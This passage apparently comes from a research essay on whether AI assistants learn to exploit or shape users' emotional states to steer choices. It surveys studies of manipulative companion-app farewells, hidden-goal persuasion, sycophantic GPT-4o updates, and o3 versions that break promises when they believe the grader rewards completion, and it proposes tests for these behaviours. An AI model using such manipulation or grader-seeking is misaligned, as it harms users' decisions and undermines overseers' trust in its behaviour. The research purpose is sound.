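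In the first task, 157 volunteers chose repeatedly between two squares, and some choices earned a smiley face. The adversary had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square but could decide when. The volunteers chose the square the adversary favoured 70% of the time. The adversary mostly placed the other square's rewards on turns when people were unlikely to choose it, so they seldom earned those rewards.

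The second task is closer to state exploitation. People had to press the space bar when they saw a common shape and hold back when they saw a rare one. The adversary controlled only when the rare shapes appeared. In the data used to train the simulated person, people made more mistakes on rare shapes later in the task, and the adversary moved more of the rare shapes towards the end. It didn't bunch them all together, probably because people would then have stayed alert for a short time and caught them. Volunteers made 11.7 errors on average when the adversary set the order, compared with 9.5 when the order was random.

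This adversary received no information about the person it was interacting with. It had learned from records of other people's choices to save the hard decisions until attention had faded. Dana's assistant could do the same by always raising the renewal at the end of a long session, without detecting that she was tired.

The third task was an investment game with ten rounds. In each round, the volunteer received 20 units and could give some to the adversary. The researchers tripled this amount, and the adversary decided how much to return. When trained to maximise its own earnings, the adversary repaid generously at first, cut its repayments sharply once people trusted it, and returned nothing in the last round. Reinforcement learning had found a policy that gave up reward early to change the other player's behaviour and profit later. However, trusting a partner does not mean deliberating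 less, and it was reasonable to invest more with one who had been repaying well. Another adversary, trained to make the two players' earnings equal, also built trust early.

*Learning to Influence Human Behavior with Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Levine and Dragan, 2023) used a simplified version of the cooking game *Overcooked*, in which two players make soup together. Tomato soup was worth twice as much as other soups, so a player who fetched onions kept the team's score down. The agent learned to block the way to the onions until its partner seemed to be heading for the tomatoes, and then to return to its own work. It couldn't observe its partner's strategy, so it estimated it from their recent moves.

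Teams with this agent scored higher than teams with agents that made no such estimate. The agents all scored about the same with a scripted partner who always fetched onions, so the advantage with people seems to have come from changing what the people did. Hong and colleagues also report that scores improved between the start and end of each game, but some improvement would happen anyway because nobody can deliver soup until the first pot has cooked. Only ten people took part, and the influence was meant to help the team.

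The agent had learned entirely from recordings of people playing with each other. In a separate experiment, an agent learned to leave a plate near its partner, who then served the soup. Nobody in the recordings had done this. Some players had put plates down for other reasons, some had picked up plates that were nearby, and the training method combined the two. An operator's chat logs might similarly include some conversations in which a message alarmed a customer and others in which an alarmed customer renewed. This kind of training could then teach the assistant to alarm customers so that they renew, even if it had never tried that before. Hong and colleagues suggest dialogue as one area for testing their findings next.

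### What companies found with their own customers

The company Chai runs an app on which people talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how Chai made these conversations longer. The chatbot wrote several possible replies to each message, usually four, and a second model chose the one most likely to keep the user talking. This selection lengthened conversations by up to 70%, even though no later rounds of reinforcement changed the chatbot itself.

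A 30-day test compared different ways of choosing replies. Choosing the replies most likely to keep the conversation going lengthened conversations by 24% and raised the share of users still active on day 30 by 12%. Choosing the replies users were least likely to ask the chatbot to rewrite lengthened conversations by only 4% but raised that share by 25%. Some of the extra conversation under the first method may have been compulsive, or the replies may have been confusing, since a confusing reply also prompts another message.

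Williams and colleagues note that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm occurred on platforms known to optimise for user feedback, including Chai's, and suggest that this training could have contributed. The cases alone can't establish this, because companion apps may also attract more people in distress.

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) at Meta traced one unwanted tactic back to the data. They trained the company's assistant on "love" reactions, the hearts that users attach to about one in a thousand of its messages. The researchers trained a model to predict hearts and used its predictions as a reward, alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety. In a live A/B test, giving hearts a small weight increased them by 9.7%, and a larger weight increased them by 28%. Helpfulness scores fell by 4% with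 the small weight and by 16% with the larger one.

People often use a heart to end a pleasant conversation, so messages containing the word "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The assistant trained with the larger weight began to say goodbye to people who weren't leaving, and in some conversations it did so on every turn. The share of its messages containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%. By a rough calculation, the extra goodbyes would explain only about 2 of the 28 percentage points, even if they were as popular as the earlier ones. Most of the increase probably came from a more cheerful tone. The increase was largest in role-play, relationship support and companionship.

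Training on heart reactions made Meta's assistant more likely to end conversations, while Chai's selection method made conversations longer. So the choice of signal matters a great deal, and its effects can be hard to predict. Neither company measured how carefully its users made decisions, so we don't know whether a warmer or more absorbing chatbot makes people easier to steer.

The most prominent case is OpenAI's April 25, 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI said the updated model had tried to please users by flattering them and by "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions, or reinforcing negative emotions". The company withdrew the update after users complained.

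OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with other changes. Willison (2025) quotes OpenAI's conclusion that, together, the changes had weakened the influence of its main reward signal. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that some testers felt the model was slightly off, but that OpenAI launched it because of good results in A/B tests. Those tests also relied partly on users' thumbs ratings, so they shared a weakness with the training.

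OpenAI's model that urged impulsive actions is the closest example from a real product to an assistant that makes people less deliberate. But OpenAI described the model's replies, not how its users then made decisions. Users may have given a thumbs-up because they enjoyed the encouragement. Nothing OpenAI published shows that the model urged impulsive actions because impulsive users gave better ratings.

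In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That change should discourage flattery that users soon tire of, but not influence that works more slowly.

### Models that aim for the reward

In the simple kind of training described at the start, an assistant has to try a tactic by chance before training can reinforce it. A model that has learned to work out what its grader rewards and provide it might not need to find the tactic by chance. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) tested for this kind of reward-seeking in versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run that included no safety training.

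The researchers trained two copies of each version of the model, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. In the other, these preferences are reversed. The researchers then gave both copies a task they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise. In a late version, the copy taught that the grader rewards completion broke the promise 87% of the time, compared with 9% for the copy taught that the grader rewards honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. More training had made the model's behaviour depend much more on what it believed the grader rewards.

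This experiment involved graders, not users or their states. But suppose a similar model believed that its score depended on Dana renewing. It might infer that flustered customers renew more often and act on that, even if no one had rewarded it for alarming anybody. Højmark and colleagues point out that reward-seeking can vary with context. A model might reason about graders in tasks that resemble its training and behave differently in ordinary chat.

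### Whether an assistant would lower β first and ask second

None of these studies trained an assistant over many turns on users whose decision quality depended on what it told them. Two came close. The adversary in the investment game gave up money to build trust and later exploited it. In Williams and colleagues' advice setting, the assistant learned to persuade users to do something that would make them rate it more highly in the next turn. Training can therefore produce a two-step plan within a conversation, but those users didn't become worse at making decisions.

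Williams and colleagues also trained over as many as ten steps. The training was unstable, and harmful behaviour didn't increase significantly compared with one or two steps. They concluded that their method wasn't good enough at optimising over long conversations, so the result is weak evidence of what a better method would learn.

Even with a good method, a short experiment could miss the behaviour. In the earlier example with two subscriptions, alarming Dana first and asking second earned only 1.24 times as much as two plain requests. If training copies conversations in proportion to the points they earn, and one conversation in a thousand starts with the alarm, alarming first would take 33 rounds to become more common than making two plain requests. A single message that both alarms and asks would take eight rounds.

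A suitable experiment could use simulated customers like Dana, whose β drops to 0.5 for the next two requests after an alarming message. By the earlier calculation, an assistant trained on renewals should learn to send the alarming message first when it has three turns but not when it has two. If a second assistant, trained on customers whose β never changes, didn't learn to do this, the first would meet Kasirzadeh and Evans's definition of exploiting user tampering.

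The designers of this experiment would still have chosen how much alarm lowers β. They could base that number on evidence by following Dezfouli and colleagues and fitting the simulated customers to choices real people made both when calm and when alarmed. They could then try the trained assistant on volunteers, with small sums of money at stake.

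## What happens when assistants use emotion and pressure on real people

Researchers have tested manipulative assistants on volunteers, but they usually told the assistant what to do instead of letting it learn this in training. Their experiments can show whether frightening, flattering or hurrying Dana would work, and to some extent why, but not whether an assistant would learn these tactics.

An emotional message can influence someone through its content or through the state it leaves them in. A researcher could separate these effects by keeping the message the same and varying the person's state, or by measuring how well people make an unrelated decision right afterwards. The experiments on emotional tactics did neither, so telling the two effects apart in their results requires interpretation.

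### Goodbyes on companion apps

Companion apps offer chatbots that play friends, partners or confidants. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, examined how these chatbots reply when a user tries to leave. In records from three chatbots, users said goodbye in 11.5% to 23.2% of conversations, and the share exceeded half among some of the longest conversations.

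The researchers audited six popular apps. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with the chatbot, and then sent a stock farewell such as "I think I'll log off now". Two people classified 200 replies from each app. They judged 59% of PolyBuzz's replies to be emotionally manipulative, 57% of Talkie's, 31% of Replika's, 26.5% of Character.ai's and 13.5% of Chai's. The share across these five apps was 37.4%, and the sixth app, Flourish, produced no such replies. The most common tactic was to complain that the user was leaving too soon. Other replies implied that the chatbot would suffer, demanded an answer, hinted at something worth staying for, or described physically holding the user back.

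Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, shows that a companion chatbot can let users leave without manipulating them. We can't tell from the audit why the other apps don't. Their developers may have asked for clinginess, training may have rewarded it, or the popular characters the researchers picked on some apps may have possessive personalities. If users of the five apps said goodbye as often as the people in the chat records, manipulative farewells would appear in roughly 4% to 9% of conversations.

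To test whether these replies work, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 American adults chat with a GPT-4 chatbot called Jessie for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. Jessie answered with either a neutral goodbye or one of five manipulative replies taken from the audit. People could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes, and they didn't know they would be paid for the extra time. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read one of these replies in an exchange with a fictional app and rated how likely they would be to stop using it.

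| Reply to the goodbye | Messages sent afterwards | Seconds spent afterwards | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Hints that it has one more thing to say | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm, in role-play | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| Complains that the user is leaving already | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| Pleads that it exists only for the user | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

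The paper's headline claim, that manipulative farewells raise engagement by up to 14 times, comes from the increase in messages after the hint. The multiple is large because people who got a neutral goodbye hardly ever wrote again. The absolute difference is only about three messages and 80 seconds.

### Why curiosity and anger kept people talking

After the chat, people rated how curious, angry, guilty and entertained they had felt when they read Jessie's reply. The researchers used *mediation analysis*, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate variable. Curiosity accounted for part of the hint's effect on how many messages and words people wrote and how long they stayed. Anger accounted for some of the extra messages and words after all five manipulative replies, but not for extra time, probably because angry people told the chatbot off and left. Guilt and enjoyment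 did not account for any of the effects.

The conversations themselves fit this account. De Freitas and colleagues read 250 conversations in which people kept writing. Everyone who answered the hint showed curiosity, typically by asking what Jessie wanted to say. About a third of the people whose arm Jessie "grabbed" objected. Across all 250 conversations, three quarters of people repeated that they were leaving, and 43% replied out of politeness, a motive the ratings had not covered.

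People gave their ratings after deciding whether to stay, so some may have inferred from staying that they had been curious. A further experiment with 1,160 people reduces this concern about the hint. The hint raised average curiosity from about 51 to 68 on a 100-point scale and left enjoyment unchanged. It also worked equally well after five minutes of chat and after fifteen, so its effect didn't depend on the user being tired or having bonded with the chatbot.

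The hint probably didn't make anyone less deliberate. Asking "What is it?" takes a few seconds and is the only way to find out, so even a careful person might ask. The tactic works by withholding information, as clickbait does. Anger is more likely to make people less deliberate, but these people used it to resist. We would have learned more if Jessie had then tried to sell them something, as in the paywall quarrels that some users of romantic chatbots described.

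The risk to the company also differs by tactic. Role-played restraint and pleading made people much more likely to say they would quit the app and warn others about it. Restraint also raised their agreement that the company deserved to be sued, from 17 to 37 out of 100. The hint had no measurable effect of this kind, although people rated it as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye. Intentions about a fictional app may not predict what customers do. But if these results hold, training a chatbot to keep customers for years would not protect users from the hint. The company would have good reason to drop the pleading but no reason to drop the hint, which was also the most effective tactic.

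### Hidden goals with and without psychological tactics

The farewell experiments did not test the tactic and the goal separately. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried to do so in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*. They gave 233 people hypothetical dilemmas about either purchases or emotional problems, such as a conflict with someone. Each dilemma had one good option and three harmful ones, such as buying far more than one needs or blaming oneself. People rated the options before and after talking to an assistant.

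One assistant simply tried to help. The other two each had a hidden goal. One of them had instructions to influence people covertly, and the other had a set of established psychological tactics. The table shows how often people switched to a harmful option.

| Type of decision | Helpful assistant | Hidden goal | Hidden goal with tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Emotional problems | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |

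(The paper's abstract gives 35.8% for the helpful assistant and 62.3% for the hidden goal in purchases, which doesn't change the conclusion.)

The hidden goal had a large effect, and adding the tactics made no measurable difference. The tactics may even have made the hidden goal easier to notice. In the purchase dilemmas, 29% of people who faced the tactics mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, compared with 13% of those who faced only the hidden goal.

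The study can't rule out that emotional pressure works. With about 39 people in each group, it could easily have missed a difference of ten percentage points. The assistant with only a hidden goal was also allowed to make emotional appeals. The assistant with the tactics hardly used pressure. It relied most on making people feel good, and created urgency in 3.0% of its replies about purchases and 0.3% of those about emotional problems.

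Because the dilemmas were hypothetical, nobody stood to lose money or a friend. People may have thought less carefully than they would in real life, which would exaggerate the assistants' influence, but they also had little reason to feel alarmed. In the emotional dilemmas, people became slightly more likely to switch to a harmful option as they worked through the scenarios. They may have been getting tired or coming to trust the assistant, or the trend may have been due to chance (*p* = 0.06).

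*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger set of experiments at Google DeepMind that used a similar comparison. The 10,101 participants were in the United States, Britain and India, and the topic was a public policy, an investment or a food supplement. Some participants read cards that argued mainly for one side. Others talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of persuading them. In one version, the model had instructions not to deceive anyone or invent facts. In the other, it had instructions to use manipulative tactics from a list of eight, including appeals to fear, appeals to guilt and false urgency.

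The table shows the share of people who changed sides, among those who initially disagreed with the cards or the model.

| Topic | Cards | Hidden goal | Hidden goal with tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Investment | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Supplements | 46% | 41% | 55% |

In the policy conversations, the instruction to manipulate raised the share of replies containing a listed tactic from 8.8% to 30.3% but changed few additional minds. In the investment conversations, it strengthened existing views more (49% against 42%), but the small difference in how many people reversed their views could be due to chance. When people could stake a bonus on their chosen investment, 62% did so after the tactics, 60% after the hidden goal alone and 52% after the cards. Participants believed this money was real, so the finding that tactics add little doesn't depend entirely on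 hypothetical choices.

Supplements are the exception. The model persuaded 14 percentage points more people with the tactics than with the hidden goal alone, which did no better than the cards. But people also rated the model without tactics as less knowledgeable on this topic, at 2.8 out of 5 against 3.3 for the version with tactics. Akbulut and colleagues suspect that Gemini's health safeguards made it repetitive. The instruction to manipulate may therefore have helped partly by making the model more engaging.

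In the policy conversations, people were less likely to move towards the model's view when it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to when it maligned opponents or cast doubt on the person's surroundings. These are only correlations, and a model may well use guilt because someone is already resisting. Another language model identified the tactics, and it matched human judgement only 57% of the time on deliberately difficult examples. The results show that counting an assistant's emotional appeals is a poor way to estimate its influence, but not that frightening people backfires.

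### Facts as a means of persuasion

If emotional tactics often add little, other factors must explain most of an assistant's persuasiveness. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) tested such factors in large experiments, reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence*. According to Akbulut and colleagues' summary, how fact-rich a model's replies were mattered more than the model's size or how closely it tailored its message to the person. Experiments with voters in the United States, Canada and Poland point to the same conclusion.

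To change Dana's opinion of photo storage, an assistant should therefore probably give her information. That is reassuring only if the information is accurate and complete. If the assistant selects facts that favour renewing and leaves out the cheaper competitor, she could weigh those facts carefully and still be misled.

These experiments measured what people believed, so they say less about state shaping, which can affect a purchase without changing any opinion.

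### Accepting answers without checking them

People may also deliberate less when they use an assistant that applies neither emotion nor pressure. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) studied how 1,372 people used an AI's answers on an adapted version of the puzzle test that includes the bat and ball. According to *“Cognitive surrender” leads AI users to abandon logical thinking, research finds*, people accepted the AI's faulty reasoning 73.2% of the time and overruled it 19.7% of the time.

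Shaw and Nave call this *cognitive surrender*, meaning that people adopt an AI's output with minimal scrutiny. It was more common among people who trusted AI more, and among those who scored lower on reasoning ability or on *need for cognition*, a measure of how much someone enjoys thinking hard. In an interview with Wharton Executive Education (2026), Shaw points to AI's confident tone and how rarely it says a subject is outside its expertise.

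Unlike the states considered so far, surrender may not go away with rest. Dana might follow a trusted assistant as readily on Monday morning as at midnight on Wednesday. Surrender can also be sensible, as when a user approves an agent's requests unread when nearly all of them are fine. It becomes dangerous when an assistant that gives good answers all day recommends something its operator is paid to sell. The assistant would not need to tire or frighten Dana, because its good answers would already have led her to stop checking.

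OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in January 2026, according to *Just Ask for a Table* (2026). The paper tests models that an operator has told to favour sponsored products, and finds that a short request for a table defeats the sponsored recommendations. But the user has to think of asking, and a tired or trusting user seems less likely to do so.

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) describes an experiment closer to Dana's case than the political studies are. People chose a book, and the researchers secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. Some people used an ordinary search page that ranked sponsored books higher. Others used a chatbot that only listed them first, or one that promoted them. If promotion had no effect, people would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

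The researchers also offered people a dollar instead of the book, to see how much they valued their choice, and let them choose again after they learned about the sponsorship. The second choice helps check for steering by showing whether people keep a preference once they know where it came from. But it can't show whether the chatbot had made them less deliberate, because a careful person might also switch on learning that the adviser had a motive.

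### Distress in real conversations

Experimenters can't ethically put people into serious distress to see whether they become easier to steer, but real conversations already contain plenty of distress. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations people had with Anthropic's assistant Claude during one week in December 2025. To protect privacy, they had Claude models rate and summarise the conversations.

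The models screened conversations for *disempowerment potential*. This is the potential to give the user false beliefs, replace their moral judgement with the AI's, or lead them to hand over decisions that ought to reflect their own values. Severe cases were rare. The most common, severe potential for false beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At a hundred million conversations a day, that rate would produce about 76,000 such conversations.

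The models also rated how vulnerable each user seemed. Their scale covered acute distress and impaired decision-making, so it partly measures whether users were in a less deliberate state. About one conversation in 300 showed severe vulnerability. Disempowerment potential and signs that the harm had occurred were both more common the more vulnerable the user seemed.

We would expect this pattern if distressed people are easier to steer, but it could also arise because they bring different problems. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe disempowerment potential, compared with less than 1% of those about software. Users themselves generally asked for the verdicts and scripts, and nothing in the study suggests that Claude had caused their distress or waited for it.

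The clearest signs of bad decisions came from roughly 50 cases in which people sent messages that Claude had drafted or coached them on, often to a partner or relative, and then regretted it. One cluster of these conversations included phrases such as "it wasn't me" and "I regretted it instantly". These sound like people who acted in the heat of the moment and then came to their senses, but a carefully considered message can also go badly, and a transcript seldom shows how much thought someone gave a message before sending it.

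Users' ratings suggest how training might make this worse. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received more approval than average, while those in which users had visibly acted against their own values received much less. The timing of a rating therefore matters, because a person may like a draft when they receive it and hate it once they have sent it. An assistant trained mainly on immediate ratings would learn from the first reaction.

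Sharma and colleagues also tested a model of the kind that developers use to score replies in training. They wrote 360 artificial prompts that invited disempowering answers, had Claude answer each one 32 times, and used the model to score the answers. Choosing the highest-scoring answers did not change the share of disempowering ones much, so training on these scores would not have taught Claude to take over people's decisions or discouraged it from doing so.

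### Warning people as it happens

If people often fail to notice manipulation, an interface could point it out. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) tested one such interface, DISARM, with 488 Americans. Everyone asked for advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden goal. For example, it might nudge someone towards high-risk decisions when they wanted help managing money.

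About half the participants used an ordinary chat window. For the others, a notice after the chatbot's third reply warned that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, a tag under each manipulative reply labeled the pressure as emotional, cognitive or social. Participants who opened the reply could see the relevant words highlighted, with an explanation of the tactic and the hidden motive behind it. A summary also showed a running count across the conversation.

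People without the disclosures moved an average of 15.3 points towards the chatbot's goal on a 100-point scale of belief. Those with the disclosures moved 3.3 points, or 78% less. They also trusted the chatbot's intentions less, rating them 3.5 out of 7, compared with 5.0 in the group without disclosures. The disclosures had a smaller but still substantial effect on whether people planned to follow the chatbot's advice.

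DISARM worked much better than the "Are you sure?" prompt that Bogliacino and colleagues tested, which barely changed people's choices. This is probably because the prompt repeated what people already knew, whereas people learned from DISARM that their adviser was working against them. But Smith and colleagues tested all the parts of the interface together, so a single sentence about the hidden motive might have protected people nearly as well as the running commentary on tactics.

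Most people didn't confront the chatbot, even when they had been warned. They showed no resistance in 40% of their messages and challenged its motives in fewer than 5%. More often, they argued with its claims or asked for something more specific. People who resisted more tended to change their beliefs less, but they may have been harder to persuade in the first place.

A commercial version of DISARM would have to detect manipulative tactics itself, which would be difficult. In the study, the chatbot wrote down its tactic and motive before each reply, and the interface displayed them. A company that wanted to manipulate its customers would not supply such notes. When the researchers asked a language model to identify the tactics from the text alone, it agreed with the two human annotators barely more often than chance, and the annotators agreed only moderately with each other.

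A less accurate detector would also raise false alarms. Every participant talked to a manipulative chatbot, so the study doesn't show how much the warnings would damage trust in an honest one. Participants' general trust in AI assistants fell during the study, with or without the disclosures.

The people in the study had half an hour and no particular reason to rush. Exhausted or frightened users would need the notice most, but they might dismiss it as readily as a cookie banner. State exploitation may also leave no trace in the words, so there would be nothing to highlight. A useful disclosure would have to tell Dana why she was getting the message at that hour.

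## How to test an assistant for shaping its user's state

Suppose Dana's assistant asks her forty questions about her settings and then asks her to renew. The transcript alone can't tell us whether the assistant learned to tire her out or was just being thorough. To show that it shapes her state in order to steer her, a tester has to establish three things:

- *Changed state*: the assistant's messages made her less deliberate.
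- *Changed choice*: she chose differently because of this.
- *Dependence on reward*: the assistant would have acted differently if her state had not affected its reward.

The last of these follows Kasirzadeh and Evans's definition of exploiting user tampering. An assistant can meet some of these conditions without the others. A tax assistant's questions might exhaust Dana so much that she approves a faulty return, but if it would ask the same questions without the reward, its behaviour doesn't depend on the reward. Another assistant might learn to start countdowns because they made simulated customers panic in training, and then use them on real shoppers, who ignore them.

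A tester can study an assistant's dependence on reward without involving real users, because it is a property of the assistant. Testing whether people's states and choices change requires human participants.

### Matched versions of the assistant

The most direct test of dependence on reward is to train two assistants that differ only in whether the user's state matters. In the pair proposed earlier, for example, alarm made only one assistant's simulated customers worse at deciding. But only a developer can repeat a commercial assistant's training, which would be expensive for a large model.

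A cheaper test changes the instructions given to an assistant that has already been trained. Suppose a tester tells two copies of the same assistant to get Dana to renew, but tells one that she will decide at the end of the chat and the other that she will decide at ten the next morning. Good reasons for renewing would help both copies. Frightening her or giving her a long questionnaire would mainly help the first, because she will have recovered by morning. If the first copy started a countdown in 10% of conversations and the second in 5%, the tester would need about 435 conversations with each copy for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

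The delay also gives Dana time to forget what she heard or to compare prices, so the copies may differ in harmless ways too. More seriously, the test may miss habits. If training has made countdowns routine, the assistant may start them in both versions, and the tester will find no difference. A positive result is therefore more informative than a negative one. Højmark and colleagues' method of training two copies of a model on different invented documents could change the assistant's expectations more thoroughly than an instruction, though it might not remove a habit either. One set of documents could describe hurried customers as more likely to renew, and the other as more likely to cancel.

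*The Customer Never Sees the Goal* describes a similar comparison, using 15 language models and 540 everyday decisions. The researchers asked each model 20 times which of two options it recommended, and kept the decisions it answered consistently. They then told the model to promote the option it had not recommended. In one example, an airline customer who was short of money had to choose between a $420 refund and a $150 voucher. Without instructions to promote either option, the model recommended the refund every time. When told to promote the voucher, it cited her tight finances as a reason to take it.

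The researchers also varied one sentence in the customer's message, so that the customer was either too anxious to think straight or calm. They measured targeting as

(E(goal, anxious) − E(no goal, anxious)) − (E(goal, calm) − E(no goal, calm)),

where E is the share of replies that use the customer's situation as a reason or as pressure to accept the promoted option. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the goal raises this share from 1% to 12% for anxious customers and from 1% to 5% for calm ones. Targeting is then 11 − 4, or 7 percentage points. Subtracting the calm customers' figure removes whatever the goal does to everyone.

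Across the nine open models, targeting was 6.7 points for anxiety and 10.4 points for money trouble. It was negative for customers who said they knew little about the subject, so the models didn't exploit every weakness. One of the other six models, GPT-6.1-sol, promoted the operator's option in at most 2.1% of its replies, no matter what instructions it had.

The result for anxiety is good evidence that many models will exploit a customer's state when an operator gives them a goal. It doesn't show that they will shape that state, because the customers arrived anxious and the researchers scored one reply at a time. The comparison also varied whether the model had a goal, not whether the customer's state could help it reach that goal. A tester could vary the latter by giving every copy of the model the goal and changing only the timing of the customer's decision.

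### What existing tests score

Most published tests check a model's responses for signs of manipulation. In *DarkBench*, Kran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) sent 660 prompts to 14 models and had three other models check each response for one of six dark patterns. They designed the prompts to provoke these patterns, which appeared in 48% of responses on average. The six categories include flattery, favouring the developer's own products and trying to befriend the user, but not hurrying or tiring the user. Kran and colleagues acknowledge that the categories also omit nagging and shaming people for declining. They collected a single response to each prompt, so they couldn't have detected a tactic that takes several turns.

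*CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) scored whole conversations. It tested 13 models on 1,000 scenarios, each with a hidden instruction about the assistant's main objective. GPT-4o played the user for four turns and also rated each conversation from 0 to 10 on 15 strategies, including false urgency, emotional blackmail and encouraging dependence. False urgency averaged less than one point. None of the 15 strategies involves wearing the user down, and four turns would hardly be enough to do it.

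Yue and colleagues also rated how well the simulated user kept its independent judgement, which is a rough measure of whether the assistant changed the user's choices. Independence ratings were much lower where manipulation scores were higher (a correlation of −0.89 across averages for each model and scenario type). This correlation may exaggerate the effect, because a judge that detects manipulation in a conversation may be more likely to rate the user as giving in.

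Other tests look for attempts to persuade. Yue and colleagues describe APE, in which one model tries to persuade another on harmful topics, and PersuSafety, which covers unethical persuasion. These tests can reveal whether a model is willing to argue for something terrible. They are less suited to Dana's case, where the request to renew is harmless and the problem is what came before it.

Tests of companion and emotional-support chatbots come closer to measuring the user's state. De Freitas and colleagues' audit of companion apps covered only how the apps reply when a user says goodbye. *TEA-Bench* (2026) has longer conversations, in which a simulated user seeks emotional support and may hesitate, disagree or gradually accept what the chatbot says. To test for steering, a benchmark like this would also need to give the user a choice whose outcome matters to the chatbot's operator.

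Some developers include related tests in their safety reports. Google published results on harmful manipulation alongside Gemini 3 Pro, and Akbulut and colleagues describe the method. They distinguish *propensity*, how often a model uses manipulative tactics, from *efficacy*, how much people's beliefs and behaviour change. The distinction is useful because using more tactics often didn't produce more influence in their experiments. But they measured propensity by counting replies that contained at least one of eight tactics, so an assistant that tired people with polite questions would score zero. They measured efficacy by changes in people's beliefs and choices, and didn't check how carefully people were thinking.

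Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 lists user wellbeing among the company's standard safety evaluations. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes fixed sets of tests, monitoring during training and deployment, and adversarial audits, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour. A test for state shaping could be added to any of these programmes, but it would have to examine the order and timing of messages as well as their tone.

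A tester who has matched versions of an assistant can look for differences between them without a list of tactics. The tester can train a simple classifier on conversations from both versions, then check how often it correctly identifies which version produced a new conversation. If it is right much more than half the time, the versions behave differently, and the tester can read the conversations that separate them most clearly. These might reveal a difference nobody had thought to look for, such as the number of questions before the request.

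*The Customer Never Sees the Goal* suggests that a trained classifier can detect what a general-purpose judge misses. Classifiers trained on examples were 79% accurate at recognising replies that exploited the customer's situation, while language models without such training averaged at most 62%. The classifiers did worse on kinds of vulnerability missing from their training, but that matters less here because the tester would train the classifier on the assistant being tested.

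### What simulated users can stand in for

Testing an assistant over thousands of long conversations is only practical with simulated users, which work well enough for measuring dependence on reward. If the assistant learns to start countdowns only when they make a simulated Dana easier to steer, that result holds for the assistant even if she is unrealistic. But it can't show that a countdown would affect a real customer.

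A language model playing Dana can write that she is exhausted, but forty questions don't tire it, and a ten-minute countdown doesn't put it under time pressure. It responds to alarm based on what people have written about alarm, which may be more dramatic than what people do. *Breakdowns in Conversational AI* (2026) reports that when researchers gave simulated users only a personality, some became hostile at once and others stayed emotionally flat. The researchers fixed this by giving the user an emotional target for each phase of the conversation, such as more blame and frustration around the middle.

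Such a schedule makes conversations more realistic, but it would invalidate a test for state shaping. If the simulated Dana gets upset at turn ten whatever the assistant does, the assistant hasn't changed her state. But the assistant could still learn to wait for turn ten, so the schedule would work for testing state exploitation.

Simulated users can also change how the assistant behaves. Akbulut and colleagues found more manipulative tactics in conversations with simulated participants than in those with real people, and suggest that the two groups interact differently with the model. A developer who tested only on simulated users could therefore overestimate how often an assistant manipulates. The developer might also underestimate how often it tires users, since simulated users don't get tired and the assistant has little to gain from trying to tire them.

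Researchers have begun to check how well simulated users represent people. *SimulatorArena* (2025) noted that no benchmark existed for doing this systematically and set out to provide one. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) proposes a framework for comparing simulated and real users over several turns, and urges caution about relying on simulated users to evaluate chatbots. To study state shaping, researchers need to check whether the same messages increase simulated users' mistakes as much as real people's. A simulated user could fail this check even if it matched people's vocabulary and message length perfectly.

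### An experiment with people

An experiment on changed states and choices should use openings like those that distinguished the matched versions, so that it tests tactics the assistant uses. If the assistant tends to hurry people, for example, researchers could give each volunteer a set of photo-storage plans with assigned cash values and pay them according to their choice, as Bogliacino and colleagues did with other products. Everyone would earn more by letting the current plan lapse, so the researchers would know that renewing was a mistake.

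The assistant would first help each volunteer with an unrelated errand, such as sorting pictures. For half the volunteers, it would start a clock and keep mentioning the time. The others would do the same errand without a clock. The errand has nothing to do with the plan, so it gives no reason to renew, and any effect it has on renewals should come from the state it leaves people in. Everyone would then get the same request with no time limit. The large button would be labeled "Renew" for half of each group and "Let it lapse" for the other half.

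The table shows what the earlier model of Dana predicts if the clock lowers β from 1 to 0.71. This is a much milder state than the exhaustion in the earlier examples, where β was 0.25.

| Opening | Renewals with a large Renew button | Renewals with a large Let it lapse button | Difference |
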